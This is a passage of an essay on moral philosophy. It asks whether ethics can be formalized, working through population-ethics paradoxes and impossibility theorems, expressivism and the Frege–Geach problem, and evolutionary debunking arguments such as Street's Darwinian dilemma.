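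A model based on bargaining does somewhat better in this respect. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes experiments about a stranger who offers someone a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is away and cannot be asked. Many participants thought it acceptable to take the money if it was enough to compensate the neighbour. The model predicts that people will accept breaking the rule if the neighbour would have agreed to it in a negotiation. Its inputs included separate data on how much compensation people expected the neighbour to need, so they did not all come from the verdicts it was meant to predict. It explained important features of the judgements that models based only on rules or only on benefits could not. People were less willing to break the rule if the story described the neighbour as unreasonable.

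Each of these models covers a narrow range of cases. Mikhail's works for harm to someone's body, Guzmán's for weighing some lives against others, and the bargaining model for property and other matters people can negotiate about. None includes a rule for choosing a model when a story involves, say, a broken promise to a dying parent. *Can We Understand Moral Thinking?* (2018) argues that findings such as people's sensitivity to the difference between acts and omissions are only hints about the mechanism, and that psychologists won't understand moral thinking until they understand thinking in general.

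According to the same chapter, nobody knew how to program or train a machine to have these sensitivities. Large language models have since learned from text to give moral verdicts on almost any story, without anyone writing down the principles for them. Such a model could in principle predict people's verdicts in far more cases than a formula with two parameters could. But it has billions of parameters, and its success would not mean that any principle was short enough for a philosopher to state. Premise 4 could therefore be true even if moral judgement were as predictable as hunger.

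## Can moral verdicts be derived from a principle?

A normative formalization is supposed to determine which moral verdicts are correct, and even a perfect prediction of people's verdicts would not do that. Most philosophers test their principles against intuitions, so the origin of those intuitions might explain why the search for a moral principle has gone badly.

### The argument from a messy origin

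Greene doubts that natural selection happened to give people instincts that match any simple principle, such as the golden rule. Some of his readers compare expecting such a match to expecting the planets' orbits to be in the same proportions as the first few prime numbers.

Critics reply that planets are a poor example, because their orbits also looked arbitrary until Johannes Kepler found a law in the early 17th century. Under this law, the square of the time a planet takes to go round the sun is proportional to the cube of its distance from it. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is. The cube of 5.2 is about 141, and the square root of 141 is about 11.9, which is the number of years Jupiter takes to go round the sun.

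But Kepler's law does not determine how far each planet is from the sun, which depends on accidents in the formation of the solar system. Astronomers once had a formula for these distances, the Titius–Bode law. It fitted Uranus well when William Herschel discovered the planet in 1781, but was wrong about Neptune by nearly 30%. A messy process can evidently leave some things orderly and others not. The messy origin of moral instincts is a reason to expect that no simple principle will fit them, but people still have to look for one to find out.

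The argument also holds that one can imagine deriving a simple principle such as the golden rule from general facts about rational agents, but that it is much harder to imagine deriving every human intuition, with all its quirks. If so, a philosopher may have to choose between the principle and the intuitions. Some people who accept the argument choose the principle because they think following intuition leads to worse results, so they see the messiness of human instincts as a reason for a formal ethics.

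### Proofs and moral arguments

In a consistent mathematical system, a proved theorem cannot also be disproved. Wei Dai argues in *Morality Isn't Logical* that ethics offers no such assurance, because there is no agreed way to check whether a moral argument succeeds, and another argument can often reverse it. For all anyone knows, a person thinking about fairness is "taking a random walk" from one conclusion to another. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers give this worry some support.

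Arguments about charity can be reversed. Suppose a woman would give $100 to save one child. If all children matter equally, it seems she should be willing to give $100,000 to save a thousand. But if she would give only $200 to save a thousand, then by the same reasoning one child is worth 20 cents to her. Both calculations are correct, and arithmetic doesn't determine whether she should multiply or divide. Most people would say she should obviously multiply, but that is another moral judgement, not a proof.

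One reply to Dai is that early Greek mathematics was in a similar state. The followers of Pythagoras had no rigorous definition of a number and disagreed about whether irrational numbers exist, yet Euclid later made the subject precise. Careless reasoning about a subject does not show that it can't be made precise, and moral philosophers may just not have done so yet.

A proof settled the dispute about irrational numbers, which is hard to imagine happening in ethics. Suppose √2 is a fraction p/q in its lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even and equals 2r for some whole number r. It follows that q² = 2r², so q is even too. But the numerator and denominator of a fraction in its lowest terms can't both be even, so √2 is not a fraction. Only one assumption in this argument was in doubt, so everyone knows which one to give up. When a moral argument ends in a contradiction, several of its assumptions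 are usually open to doubt.

Dai claims only that nobody knows how to do careful moral reasoning yet, not that it is impossible. He adds that people choose a precise definition by a different kind of reasoning from the kind they can use once they have one. I think this is the main difficulty. If someone defines a fair division as an equal one, a computer can check whether a division meets that definition, but not whether the definition is right for a family in which one child is seriously ill.

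Valid moral arguments are easy to construct. For example, every lie is wrong, this would be a lie, so this would be wrong. But if the lie would keep nuclear launch codes from a terrorist, most people would sooner reject the premise that every lie is wrong than accept the conclusion. Mathematicians can reject premises too. In the 19th century they found that they could replace Euclid's fifth postulate, which concerns parallel lines, with others without contradiction, so there was more than one consistent geometry.

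### Goetz on values and their surroundings

In *Only humans can have human values*, Phil Goetz thinks that geometry has misled philosophers about ethics since Plato. Physicists can measure which geometry describes actual space, but within pure mathematics none of the consistent geometries is the true one. Goetz thinks that no system of values is the true one either. One may be more consistent than another, but there is nothing outside them to test them against.

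He also objects to treating values as a list of statements from which a person draws conclusions. In his view, a value consists of what the person knows, the processes that use this knowledge, and the environment. Changing any of these changes the value. Suppose a moth flies straight by keeping the moon at a constant angle. Near a lamp, the same mechanism makes it fly in circles. One could say that the moth mistakes the lamp for the moon, that it likes circling lamps, or that it is carrying out a fixed routine. As long as the moon was the only bright light at night, the differences between these descriptions didn't matter, so nothing in the moth's brain had to settle which was correct.

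Goetz finds the same problem in people. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but few people think that couples who use contraception are making a mistake. They treat the enjoyment as the real value, not its evolutionary purpose. A taste for sugar and fat evolved because it led to good nutrition, but many people say that this taste misfires now that sugar is cheap. If the world filled up with harmless robot snakes, would a fear of them be a value worth preserving or an error? Goetz concludes that no consistent rule separates values from errors, and that there is no fact about what human values imply in a very different environment. He was mainly arguing against the hope of building human values into AI systems.

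One commenter answered that no such rule is necessary. A person can value sweetness but value health more, so avoiding sugar doesn't mean the taste for it is an error. This is a good answer about sugar, but Goetz can ask what decides which value wins. He thinks the person's other values decide, which would have been different in another culture.

Goetz is persuasive about cases where old values leave a new question open, but his conclusion is too general. People who condemn torture have no trouble condemning a newly invented method of torture. His argument does suggest that the worst conflicts will be over questions unlike any that people faced while acquiring their values, such as how many people there should be.

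### The mere addition paradox

The philosopher Derek Parfit presented the best-known conflict about population in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a number can represent how good a life is for the person who lives it, and that any life above 0 is worth living. Compare three populations:

| Population | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
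| A+ | 10 at 100, 10 at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 at 75 | 1,500 | 75 |

A+ contains the same ten people as A, just as well off as before, and ten more whose lives are worth living. The additional people make no one else worse off, so A+ seems no worse than A.

B has the same number of people as A+, with a higher total, a higher average and complete equality. If the same 20 people live in both, then in the move to B ten of them lose 25 each and the other ten gain 35 each. So B seems better than A+. If it is, then B is also better than A, because A+ is no worse than A. Arrhenius (2013) points out in *Repugnant Conclusion* that this last step assumes that "better than" is transitive and that any two populations can be compared.

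Someone might accept that 20 people at 75 are better than 10 at 100. But the argument can start again from B, adding 20 people at 30 and then levelling everyone to about 56. Each round doubles the population and reduces everyone's welfare by a quarter:

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 75 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 40 | 56.3 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 320 | 23.7 | 7,594 |
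| 10 | 10,240 | 5.6 | 57,665 |
| 16 | 655,360 | 1.0 | 656,841 |

After 16 rounds, a population whose lives are barely worth living ranks as better than ten people with excellent lives. Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better.

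Long chains of reasoning with vague terms often go wrong, but the economist Yew-Kwang Ng needed only one round of the argument to reach its conclusion. *No Theory X in Shining Armour* describes his version, which starts with a billion people at a billion units of welfare each and adds a billion trillion people at 1 unit each. Levelling everyone to 1.01 units raises the total, so by the same two steps this vast, drab population is no worse than the original one.

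Philosophers can block the argument at the start by ranking populations by average welfare. The average falls from 100 in A to 70 in A+, so A+ is worse. But this ranking also has strange results. Suppose that instead of ten people at 40, we add to A one person whose life is full of suffering, at −50. The average falls only to about 86, so by this ranking, adding the suffering person is better than adding ten people who are glad to be alive. In Ng's example, 100 million people at 100 rise to 110 while 100 million new people appear at 80. Everyone who already existed is better off, and the newcomers have good lives, but the average falls from 100 to 95.

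Adding up total welfare avoids these results but leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers have looked for a formula in between, such as one in which each additional person counts for less. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show that, given a mild technical condition, any formula in a large class of this kind that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion. This is the result in the example of the suffering person, where adding people with bad lives is better than adding people with good ones.

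### What the impossibility theorems add

The paradox shows that certain theories have unwelcome results, and it leaves open whether a cleverer theory could do better. Impossibility theorems answer this for every possible theory at once. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- *Egalitarian dominance:* if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
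- *Non-extreme priority:* a small loss to one person can be worth it if it turns enough barely worthwhile lives into excellent ones.
- *Non-elitism:* a small loss to one well-off person can be worth it if it brings enough worse-off people up to nearly the same level.
- *Weak non-sadism:* there is some number of bad lives that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living.
- *Weak quality addition:* whatever population already exists, it is at least as good to add some number of excellent lives as to add some number of terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living.

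The theorem does not assume that adding worthwhile lives is harmless or that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Its last condition rules out a worse result, which Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which a population of terrible lives and barely worthwhile ones is better than a population of excellent lives. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion might still reject this one.

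Arrhenius's proof repeats and combines small trade-offs until the conditions contradict each other. If a small loss to one person can be worth it, so can the same loss to a thousand people, and a large loss is only a series of small ones. The proof depends on the assumption that a finite number of small steps can lead from any level of welfare to any other. The philosopher Erik Carlson rejects that assumption, and without it the proof fails.

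Other critics reject one of the conditions. Knutsson thinks a good theory should not favour the kind of trade-off Arrhenius requires, so the theorems are no problem for a view like his. In 2021, a group of 29 researchers declared that a theory of population ethics doesn't have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. They could give up weak quality addition and keep the other conditions.

The theorem is a partial exception to Dai's claim because it is a proof about ethics, and nobody can refute it with a counter-argument about fairness. But it does not determine which condition to give up, and to decide that, philosophers go back to the kind of argument Dai describes.

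### Explanations that do not rely on emotion

Several philosophers have explained why ethics is hard to reduce to a single principle without saying much about emotion or evolution. W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that there are several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend and passes a road accident on the way. He has a duty to keep the promise and a duty to help. Ross thought the duty to help is usually stronger here, but no formula ranks the duties in general, so people have to use their judgement.

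John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) goes further than Ross, who at least had a list. McDowell argues that what a good person knows is uncodifiable: no set of rules captures it. However carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would eventually give a clearly wrong answer in some case. He borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein the point that even the instruction "keep adding 2" can be interpreted in more than one way. A pupil could write 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, continue with 1,004, and insist that this was the same rule. People continue correctly because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on something besides the stated rule, a subject can be uncodifiable without being irrational.

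Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, denies that moral principles are needed. For Ross, having promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it, even if something else outweighs it. Dancy argues that the same fact can count in favour of an act in one case, and count for nothing or even against it in another. The fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I learn that you stole it from the library. Dancy thinks this is true of all reasons, including reasons for belief. That something looks red is normally a reason to think it is red, but if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.

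Peter Levine uses love as an example in *against “systematizing” in ethics*. Love often makes an act better, but sometimes makes it worse, as when a father covers up his son's crime. Levine doubts that dividing love into a good kind and a bad kind can solve the problem, because the same love can be good and bad at once. He thinks we justify a moral judgement with a story about what people did and why, not with a theory.

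A defender of principles can try to write the exceptions into the principle. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender had no right to it" deals with the stolen book. Dancy would expect endless further exceptions. But Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith point out that people learn words like "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in ways that others understand. It is hard to see how they could do this if the cases had no pattern in common. The pattern might still be too complicated to write down, which would be enough to support McDowell's view but not the more radical forms of particularism.

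### Letting principles and intuitions correct each other

Philosophers who want a moral system deal with conflicts between principles and judgements by a method Rawls called reflective equilibrium. He looked for principles that fit a person's most confident judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure after reflection. Any principle or judgement may be revised, and the person continues until everything fits.

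Ng's treatment of the Repugnant Conclusion is an example of a revision. He compares one person with 100 billion units of welfare, a billion people with 200 each, and a billion billion people with 0.001 each. Total welfare rises from the first world to the third, but most people prefer the second. Ng suggests that they prefer it because it looks like the world they live in, and because nobody can really imagine a billion billion people. If he is right, the feeling of repugnance deserves less trust, and a person could give it up and keep the principles. Others trust the feeling more than the claim that adding worthwhile lives is harmless, so they revise the claim instead.

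The method therefore need not bring people to agree, and it may only make their initial prejudices more consistent. Its defenders can reply that people have no better place to start. A principle that conflicted with everything anyone believed about right and wrong would hardly count as a principle of ethics.

Hurka, in *On Normative Ethics*, offers some evidence that systematizing works, at least in places. He explains several virtues and vices with one idea: it is good to love what is good and hate what is bad, and bad to do the reverse. If another person's pleasure is good and their pain is bad, then wanting their pleasure is benevolence, hating their pain is compassion, enjoying their pain is malice and resenting their pleasure is envy. The idea also implies that pursuing knowledge for its own sake is a virtue, if knowledge is good, so it does more than relabel these traits.

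Hurka concedes that other judgements have been much harder to systematize, such as those about when we may harm some people to prevent greater harm to others. He thinks that only a serious attempt can show whether a principle fits them, and that if none does, this may be a reason to doubt the judgements. He criticizes leaving the details to "what the virtuous person perceives" because he thinks this gives up on explaining things that have an explanation. He is addressing philosophers who seek a deep foundation for ethics, but this is also a fair criticism of McDowell.

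### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Moral judgements conflict, as we should expect if they come from a jumble of evolved emotions. But we should also expect conflicts if there are several basic duties, if morality cannot be codified, or if the subject is merely difficult. It is more informative to ask whether people's preferences conflict in the same way when morality is not involved.

People's judgments of value often conflict even when nothing moral is at stake. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a larger prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

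The population paradox also has a non-moral version, in which the table of rounds counts years instead of people. A woman who can have ten superb years of life is offered a treatment that would double the time she has left but make every year a quarter less good. She might well accept it, and accept the next one for the same reason. After 16 treatments she would have 655,360 years that are barely worth living, and she may wish she had kept the ten. Parfit made a similar comparison between a "Century of Ecstasy" and a "Drab Eternity", and thought the century would be better. Nobody else is affected, so there is nothing to feel guilty or indignant about. The difficulty seems to come from weighing quality against quantity.

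A supporter of the argument could answer that preferences about one's own life also come from evolved feelings. That may be true, but it would then explain why *preferences* resist formalization, and moral emotions would have no special part in that explanation.

Contradictions between plausible claims are also common in the rest of philosophy. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, compares the theorems with the problem of free will. People seem unable to act freely if the past determines everything they do, or if their acts are partly a matter of chance, yet they seem responsible for some of what they do. These claims can't all be true if responsibility requires freedom. Because responsibility is a moral notion and may bring moral emotions with it, Moberger's other examples are better here, such as the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every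 plank. Few people have strong feelings about that question, but philosophers still haven't agreed on an answer.

Moberger also says that particularists should expect impossibility theorems, since they think every general principle fails somewhere. But particularism fits the successes of general principles less well. Hardly anyone has a convincing counterexample to egalitarian dominance, and most people in the war dilemma traded civilians against soldiers consistently.

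Ross's view fits both the successes and the failures fairly well. If several things matter, such as how many good lives there are, how good they are and how equally people share what there is, then people will agree when all of these favour the same option and have difficulty when these conflict. Pluralism does not fully explain the theorems, though. Someone who gave each value a fixed weight would have a consistent ranking that still violated one of Arrhenius's conditions. Perhaps all five conditions look compelling because people judge each by imagining a case where only one value is at stake.

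Ross's explanation is compatible with an evolutionary one. If Cosmides and Tooby are right that selection produced separate mechanisms for separate social problems, that could be why people have several values rather than one. But the values would be just as hard to combine if people had learned them from their parents or worked them out by reasoning.

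## What an evolved origin implies about moral truth

Even if the origin of people's values doesn't explain why they conflict, it may matter to whether any of them is *true*.

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, divides moral realism into three claims: sincere moral judgements express beliefs, some of these beliefs are true, and nobody's attitudes make them true. Writers who start from the same psychology attack realism in different ways. Emotivists hold that "Lying is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false. Error theorists think it expresses a false belief. Debunkers argue that even if the belief is true, people are no longer justified in holding it once they learn how they came to it. Guzmán (2026), in a dissertation on these arguments, treats this as a question of genealogical defeat, the loss of justification that can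 follow from discovering a belief's origin.

Moral claims can't be both false and neither true nor false, so those two conclusions are incompatible. Whether moral beliefs are justified is a separate question, because an unjustified belief can still be true, like a lucky guess.

### Causes and meanings

A. J. Ayer gave a well-known statement of emotivism in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and that the word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. He thought that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or observation could count for or against it, and that basic moral claims fail this test. His argument did not rely on evolution.

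Premise 2, that the output of the moral mechanism is feeling, concerns what causes moral judgements, so it does not prove Ayer right about what they mean. Suppose a terrified hiker shouts "That's a snake!" Fear may have made him say it, but the sentence is about an animal, and it is false if the thing on the path is a stick. Similarly, indignation could cause every judgement that lying is wrong, and those judgements could still be about lying.

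Michael Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, argues that morality is an adaptation and that there is no higher authority than the emotions to appeal to. But he rejects emotivism, agreeing with its critics that people who say killing babies is wrong are not just venting emotion. He writes, "Ethics is subjective, but its meaning is objective." On his view, someone who objects to a theft means that the thief has really done wrong.

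An emotivist can answer that people misunderstand what their own moral words do. That is possible, but to defend it the emotivist has to explain how people use those words, including how they reason with them.

### Lying inside an "if"

In the 1960s the philosopher Peter Geach, building on a point of Gottlob Frege's, raised what is now called the Frege–Geach problem. Consider this argument:

1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
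2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 must accept line 3. According to emotivists, a person who says line 2 expresses disapproval of lying. But a person can accept line 1 without disapproving of lying.

If the meaning of "lying is wrong" is the disapproval it expresses, the words have different meanings in lines 1 and 2. The argument would then be no better than this one: if Ann is at the bank, she may fall in the river; Ann is at the bank, cashing a cheque; so she may fall in the river. Ordinary statements don't have this problem. "It is raining" means the same in "If it is raining, the match is off" as it does alone, although only someone who says it alone is claiming that it is raining.

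Expressivists, who developed emotivism further, have tried to explain what line 1 expresses. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Simon Blackburn proposed that line 1 expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. People who accept it disapprove of anyone who disapproves of lying but not of getting a little brother to lie. If they also accept line 2 but refuse to accept line 3, they have the combination they disapprove of.

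That is a fault, but it doesn't look like a logical one. A smoker who disapproves of smoking also falls short of her own standards without contradicting herself. Blackburn later proposed that line 1 expresses a commitment either to give up disapproving of lying or to also disapprove of getting one's brother to lie. This is closer to what "if" means, but he still has to explain what kind of attitude the commitment is and why breaking it is illogical.

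Allan Gibbard's solution in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) is more systematic. He thinks that people who call an act wrong express their acceptance of norms under which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. To handle logic, he considers every complete system of norms a person could accept, paired with every way the world could be. For the argument about lying, the possibilities fall into four groups:

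| Group | Lying | Getting your little brother to lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Wrong |
| B | Wrong | Not wrong |
| C | Not wrong | Wrong |
| D | Not wrong | Not wrong |

Line 1 rules out group B, and line 2 rules out groups C and D. Only group A is left, so line 3 follows. "Lying is wrong" picks out groups A and B both on its own and after "if", so it means the same thing in both places.

The difficulty for Gibbard is to say what "ruling out" amounts to without talking about truth. The philosopher Nicholas Unwin showed why this is hard by putting "not" in different places:

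- Ben does *not* think that lying is wrong.
- Ben thinks that lying is *not* wrong.
- Ben thinks that *not* lying is wrong.

If thinking something wrong is disapproving of it, the top sentence means that Ben does not disapprove of lying, and the bottom one means that he disapproves of not lying. That leaves no attitude for the middle sentence to express. It can't just mean that Ben lacks disapproval, because a baby lacks it too. An expressivist can say that Ben *tolerates* lying, but then has to explain why tolerating an act is inconsistent with disapproving of it. Two beliefs are inconsistent if they can't both be true, but expressivists can't simply use this explanation. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard starts by assuming that such states of mind disagree with each other. Critics reply that this is what he needed to explain.

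The argument about lying is a small piece of formal reasoning about morality, so the problem bears on whether morality resists formalization. If expressivists can explain why that argument is valid, attitudes have their own logic, and if they can't, emotivism faces a serious objection. Neither result suggests that morality resists formalization because moral sentences express emotions.

### Error and ignorance

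Richard Joyce defended an error theory in *The Myth of Morality* (2001). He argued that people who call an act wrong imply that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. Joyce thinks there are no such reasons, so he concludes that claims about wrongness are mistaken, just as claims about witches are.

Greene reaches a similar conclusion in his dissertation. He thinks ordinary moral talk rests on a projective error, in which people mistake their own reactions for a property of the world, like the baboon in his example that treats sexiness as such a property. Singer (2005) notes in *Ethics and Intuitions* that Greene calls his conclusion moral scepticism and distinguishes it from nihilism, which leaves no place for moral values at all.

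Both theories need a claim about what people mean and a claim that nothing in the world matches that meaning. Evidence that people project their feelings doesn't establish the second claim, because a projected feeling can still match the world. A nervous man who sees danger in every dog he meets is right about the dogs that are dangerous.

Ruse tries to close this gap by comparing morality to the messages that spiritualists gave bereaved families during the First World War. The messages were comforting and supposedly came from the families' dead sons. Once we understand how grief and imagination produced them, he argues, we have no reason to think that the dead were speaking. He contrasts the messages with a speeding train, which is real even though evolution explains why we notice it.

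But there was further evidence that the spiritualists' clients were mistaken. Ruse mentions that some of the "dead" soldiers were lying injured in field hospitals at the time. Nobody has shown that the moral sense is mistaken in a similar way, at least not without relying on other moral judgements.

Ruse also argues that people might have evolved a very different morality. In his example, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, felt morally obliged to hate the Russians and knew that they hated him, and this mutual hatred helped keep the peace. A species could cooperate on the same basis, with a duty to hate one's neighbour. If there is an objective morality, it might therefore be quite different from ours, and we would never know. But Ruse thinks an objective morality would have to be discoverable by decent people who looked hard enough, so he concludes that there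 is none.

A realist can reject that assumption. There may be facts about distant stars that nobody will ever discover, and there could be moral facts like that too. Without the assumption, Ruse's example supports the conclusion that we are ignorant of moral truth, not that there is none. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, thinks this sort of contingency gives debunkers a better argument than the usual one, which relies on the fact that selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true.

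Joyce drew a weaker conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Someone who discovers that their belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo comes entirely from a pill should suspend judgement until they have checked a history book, even though the belief is true. Joyce thinks evolution acted on moral belief much like the pill, so he recommends agnosticism about moral truth. An account of what caused our moral beliefs can support agnosticism more easily than the claim that all moral judgements are false. It still leaves open how we could check a moral belief independently, as a history book lets us check the belief about Napoleon.

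### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street aims at realism in particular, whereas Joyce, as Newnham (2019) explains, challenges the justification of moral judgements in general. The argument in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the truth about value or that it has one.
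3. If it has none, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If it has one, selection must have favoured ancestors who could detect truths about value, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realists therefore have no acceptable account of how selection and the truth are related.

To support step 1, Street asks us to imagine people with the opposite values, who see a person's kindness as a reason to harm that person, or think they owe more to strangers than to their own children. Such people would leave few descendants. On her account, selection acted on simple inherited tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young, and reflective judgements developed from these. If humans had evolved more like lions, with males inclined to kill other males' offspring, their ethics would probably look different.

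Street illustrates step 3 with a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides choose the course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. One objection is that people can steer, because they reflect on their values and correct them. Street answers that people can assess some of their values only by relying on other values they hold, so if evolution has distorted all of them, it has also distorted the reflection meant to correct them.

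For step 4, Street compares two explanations of why people think they should care for their children. On the tracking account, it is true that they should, and ancestors who could grasp such truths did better. On what she calls the adaptive link account, ancestors who thought this looked after their children, so more of the children survived. The second explanation doesn't require independent truths about what people should do. It also explains judgements many people now reject, such as that outsiders matter less, and why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

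An animal that notices a fire or a predator can avoid it, but it is much less clear how detecting a moral fact would have helped. Many realists think that moral facts cause nothing. As The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* explains, this makes it puzzling that evolved minds would form reliable beliefs about them.

Some critics reject step 1. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions the specific evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. Others accept that evolution has some influence on moral beliefs but think that autonomous reflection limits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who learns that evolution has biased them towards their own group can decide that the bias is unwarranted. Similarly, some of Darwin's hypothetical intelligent bees might reflect on their belief in a sacred duty to kill their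 brothers and come to doubt it. It is also hard to see how natural selection would explain the belief that people should stop having children.

On this view, Street's remark about contaminated tools assumes that evolution's influence reaches everything, which is what she needs to prove. McKay (2023) replies in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* that moral reflection is not autonomous. The evidence on reasoning gives both sides some support. Arguments do change people's verdicts, but those arguments usually start from something that already seemed right.

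Other realists accept the influence and reject step 4. David Copp holds that moral truths concern the rules a society needs in order to survive and cooperate. Selection for cooperation would then push people's beliefs roughly towards the truth. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) also defends a tracking relation and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Street replies to Copp that he needs evolved intuitions to decide that his theory of morality is correct, so he can't use the theory to show that those intuitions are reliable.

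David Enoch looks for a third factor that could connect moral beliefs with moral truths even if neither causes the other. If survival is generally good, then many of people's values will be right, because selection made people value what helps them survive. The argument depends on that premise, and a debunker will ask how Enoch knows it is true. Korman and Locke criticize a wider family of replies that try to vindicate moral beliefs without claiming that moral facts explain the beliefs or that the beliefs explain the facts.

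Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid assuming the answer by considering both the possibility that pleasure is usually good and the possibility that it isn't. If it is, selection has led people towards many true beliefs by making them value what they enjoy. If it isn't, people are badly mistaken about value, and realists should accept that. Either way, he argues, the dilemma gives realists no *new* problem. The reply is clever, but it leaves open whether pleasure is usually good.

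Realists can also object that no source of belief could pass the test. People can't check their eyesight, for example, without using their senses. Street can answer that biologists explain why accurate eyesight was useful by referring to the objects people see, while her explanation of moral belief doesn't refer to moral facts.

Street's own solution is to make truths about value depend on people's attitudes, which leaves no coincidence to explain. A person's reasons might, for example, depend on what that person would value after bringing all their judgements into equilibrium. A drawback is that a bee who still wanted to kill her brothers after perfect reflection would have a reason to do it. A normative formalization of such a view might be possible, but it would need each individual's values as an input, and its verdicts could differ between individuals.

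In *Evolutionary debunking of (arguments for) moral realism*, Levy and Weinshtock Saadon make a more modest argument, which targets one of the main reasons for believing realism: that morality *seems* objective. If natural selection explains why it seems so, the appearance is weak evidence for realism, though realism could still be true.

### Arithmetic has an evolutionary history too

The philosopher Philip Kitcher replied to Wilson and Ruse that people's ability to do arithmetic also evolved, yet nobody concludes that arithmetic is an illusion. Explaining how a capacity evolved evidently need not discredit what people learn by using it.

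A debunker can reply that a sense of number would have been useless unless it tracked real quantities. Suppose three lions are chasing a woman and two give up. If she thinks that 3 − 2 = 0, she stops running and the last lion eats her. Any explanation of why the correct belief would help her has to mention how many lions there were. By contrast, a man who believes that he must repay favours may gain friends whether or not the belief is true. According to Adams (2007), in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, explaining why mathematical beliefs are useful depends on their truth, while explaining why moral beliefs are useful does not.

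The reply works against the simplest version of Kitcher's objection, but Justin Clarke-Doane thinks it fails against a more careful one. He argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that the evolutionary challenge is equally a challenge to mathematical realism. In the later *Debunking Arguments*, he traces the apparent difference between morality and mathematics partly to a confusion between arithmetic and logic. If there is one lion behind a rock, a different lion behind a tree and no other lion anywhere, then there is a lion and another lion and no more. This is a truth of logic about lions that doesn't mention the number 2, and the woman would be in the same danger if numbers did not exist.

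Mathematical realists, however, believe that numbers exist independently of minds and of lions. The woman's survival is not evidence that her ancestors could detect such numbers. If moral beliefs are undermined because selection did not depend on moral facts, then beliefs about abstract numbers should be undermined for the same reason. Many philosophers would take this as a reason to distrust debunking arguments, since they are surer of arithmetic than of any theory about its origin. A debunker could instead give up mathematical realism and keep only the logical truths about counting lions.

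Even if morality and mathematics are equally secure or insecure in this respect, people settle mistakes in them differently. *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane, 2024) quotes G. E. Moore, who compared a person with mistaken moral views to a man who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because he began with 5 + 7 = 25. The man can correct that step by counting to 12, but Moore conceded that it is far harder to convince someone of a mistake in ethics.

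### Singer keeps some intuitions and rejects others

Peter Singer uses evolution against only some moral intuitions. For most of human history, he argues, people could only kill at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved a strong emotional response to such violence. Nobody could kill with a railway switch until a century or two ago. This would explain why people object to pushing the stranger but accept throwing the switch. Singer sees no moral importance in how long ago a method of killing became possible, so he thinks philosophers should stop looking for a principle that justifies both verdicts.

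Utilitarianism conflicts with many common intuitions, but if those intuitions deserve no weight, the conflicts don't count against it. That would remove a large obstacle to normative formalization. Singer thinks a moral theory could reject all our ordinary intuitions and still be the best answer to what we ought to do.

Utilitarians also need a starting premise, though, and the judgement that five deaths are worse than one looks like another intuition. Singer replies that this intuition is a rational one, and compares it with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Natural selection is unlikely to have produced this idea, because concern for strangers merely as fellow humans brought no evolutionary advantage.

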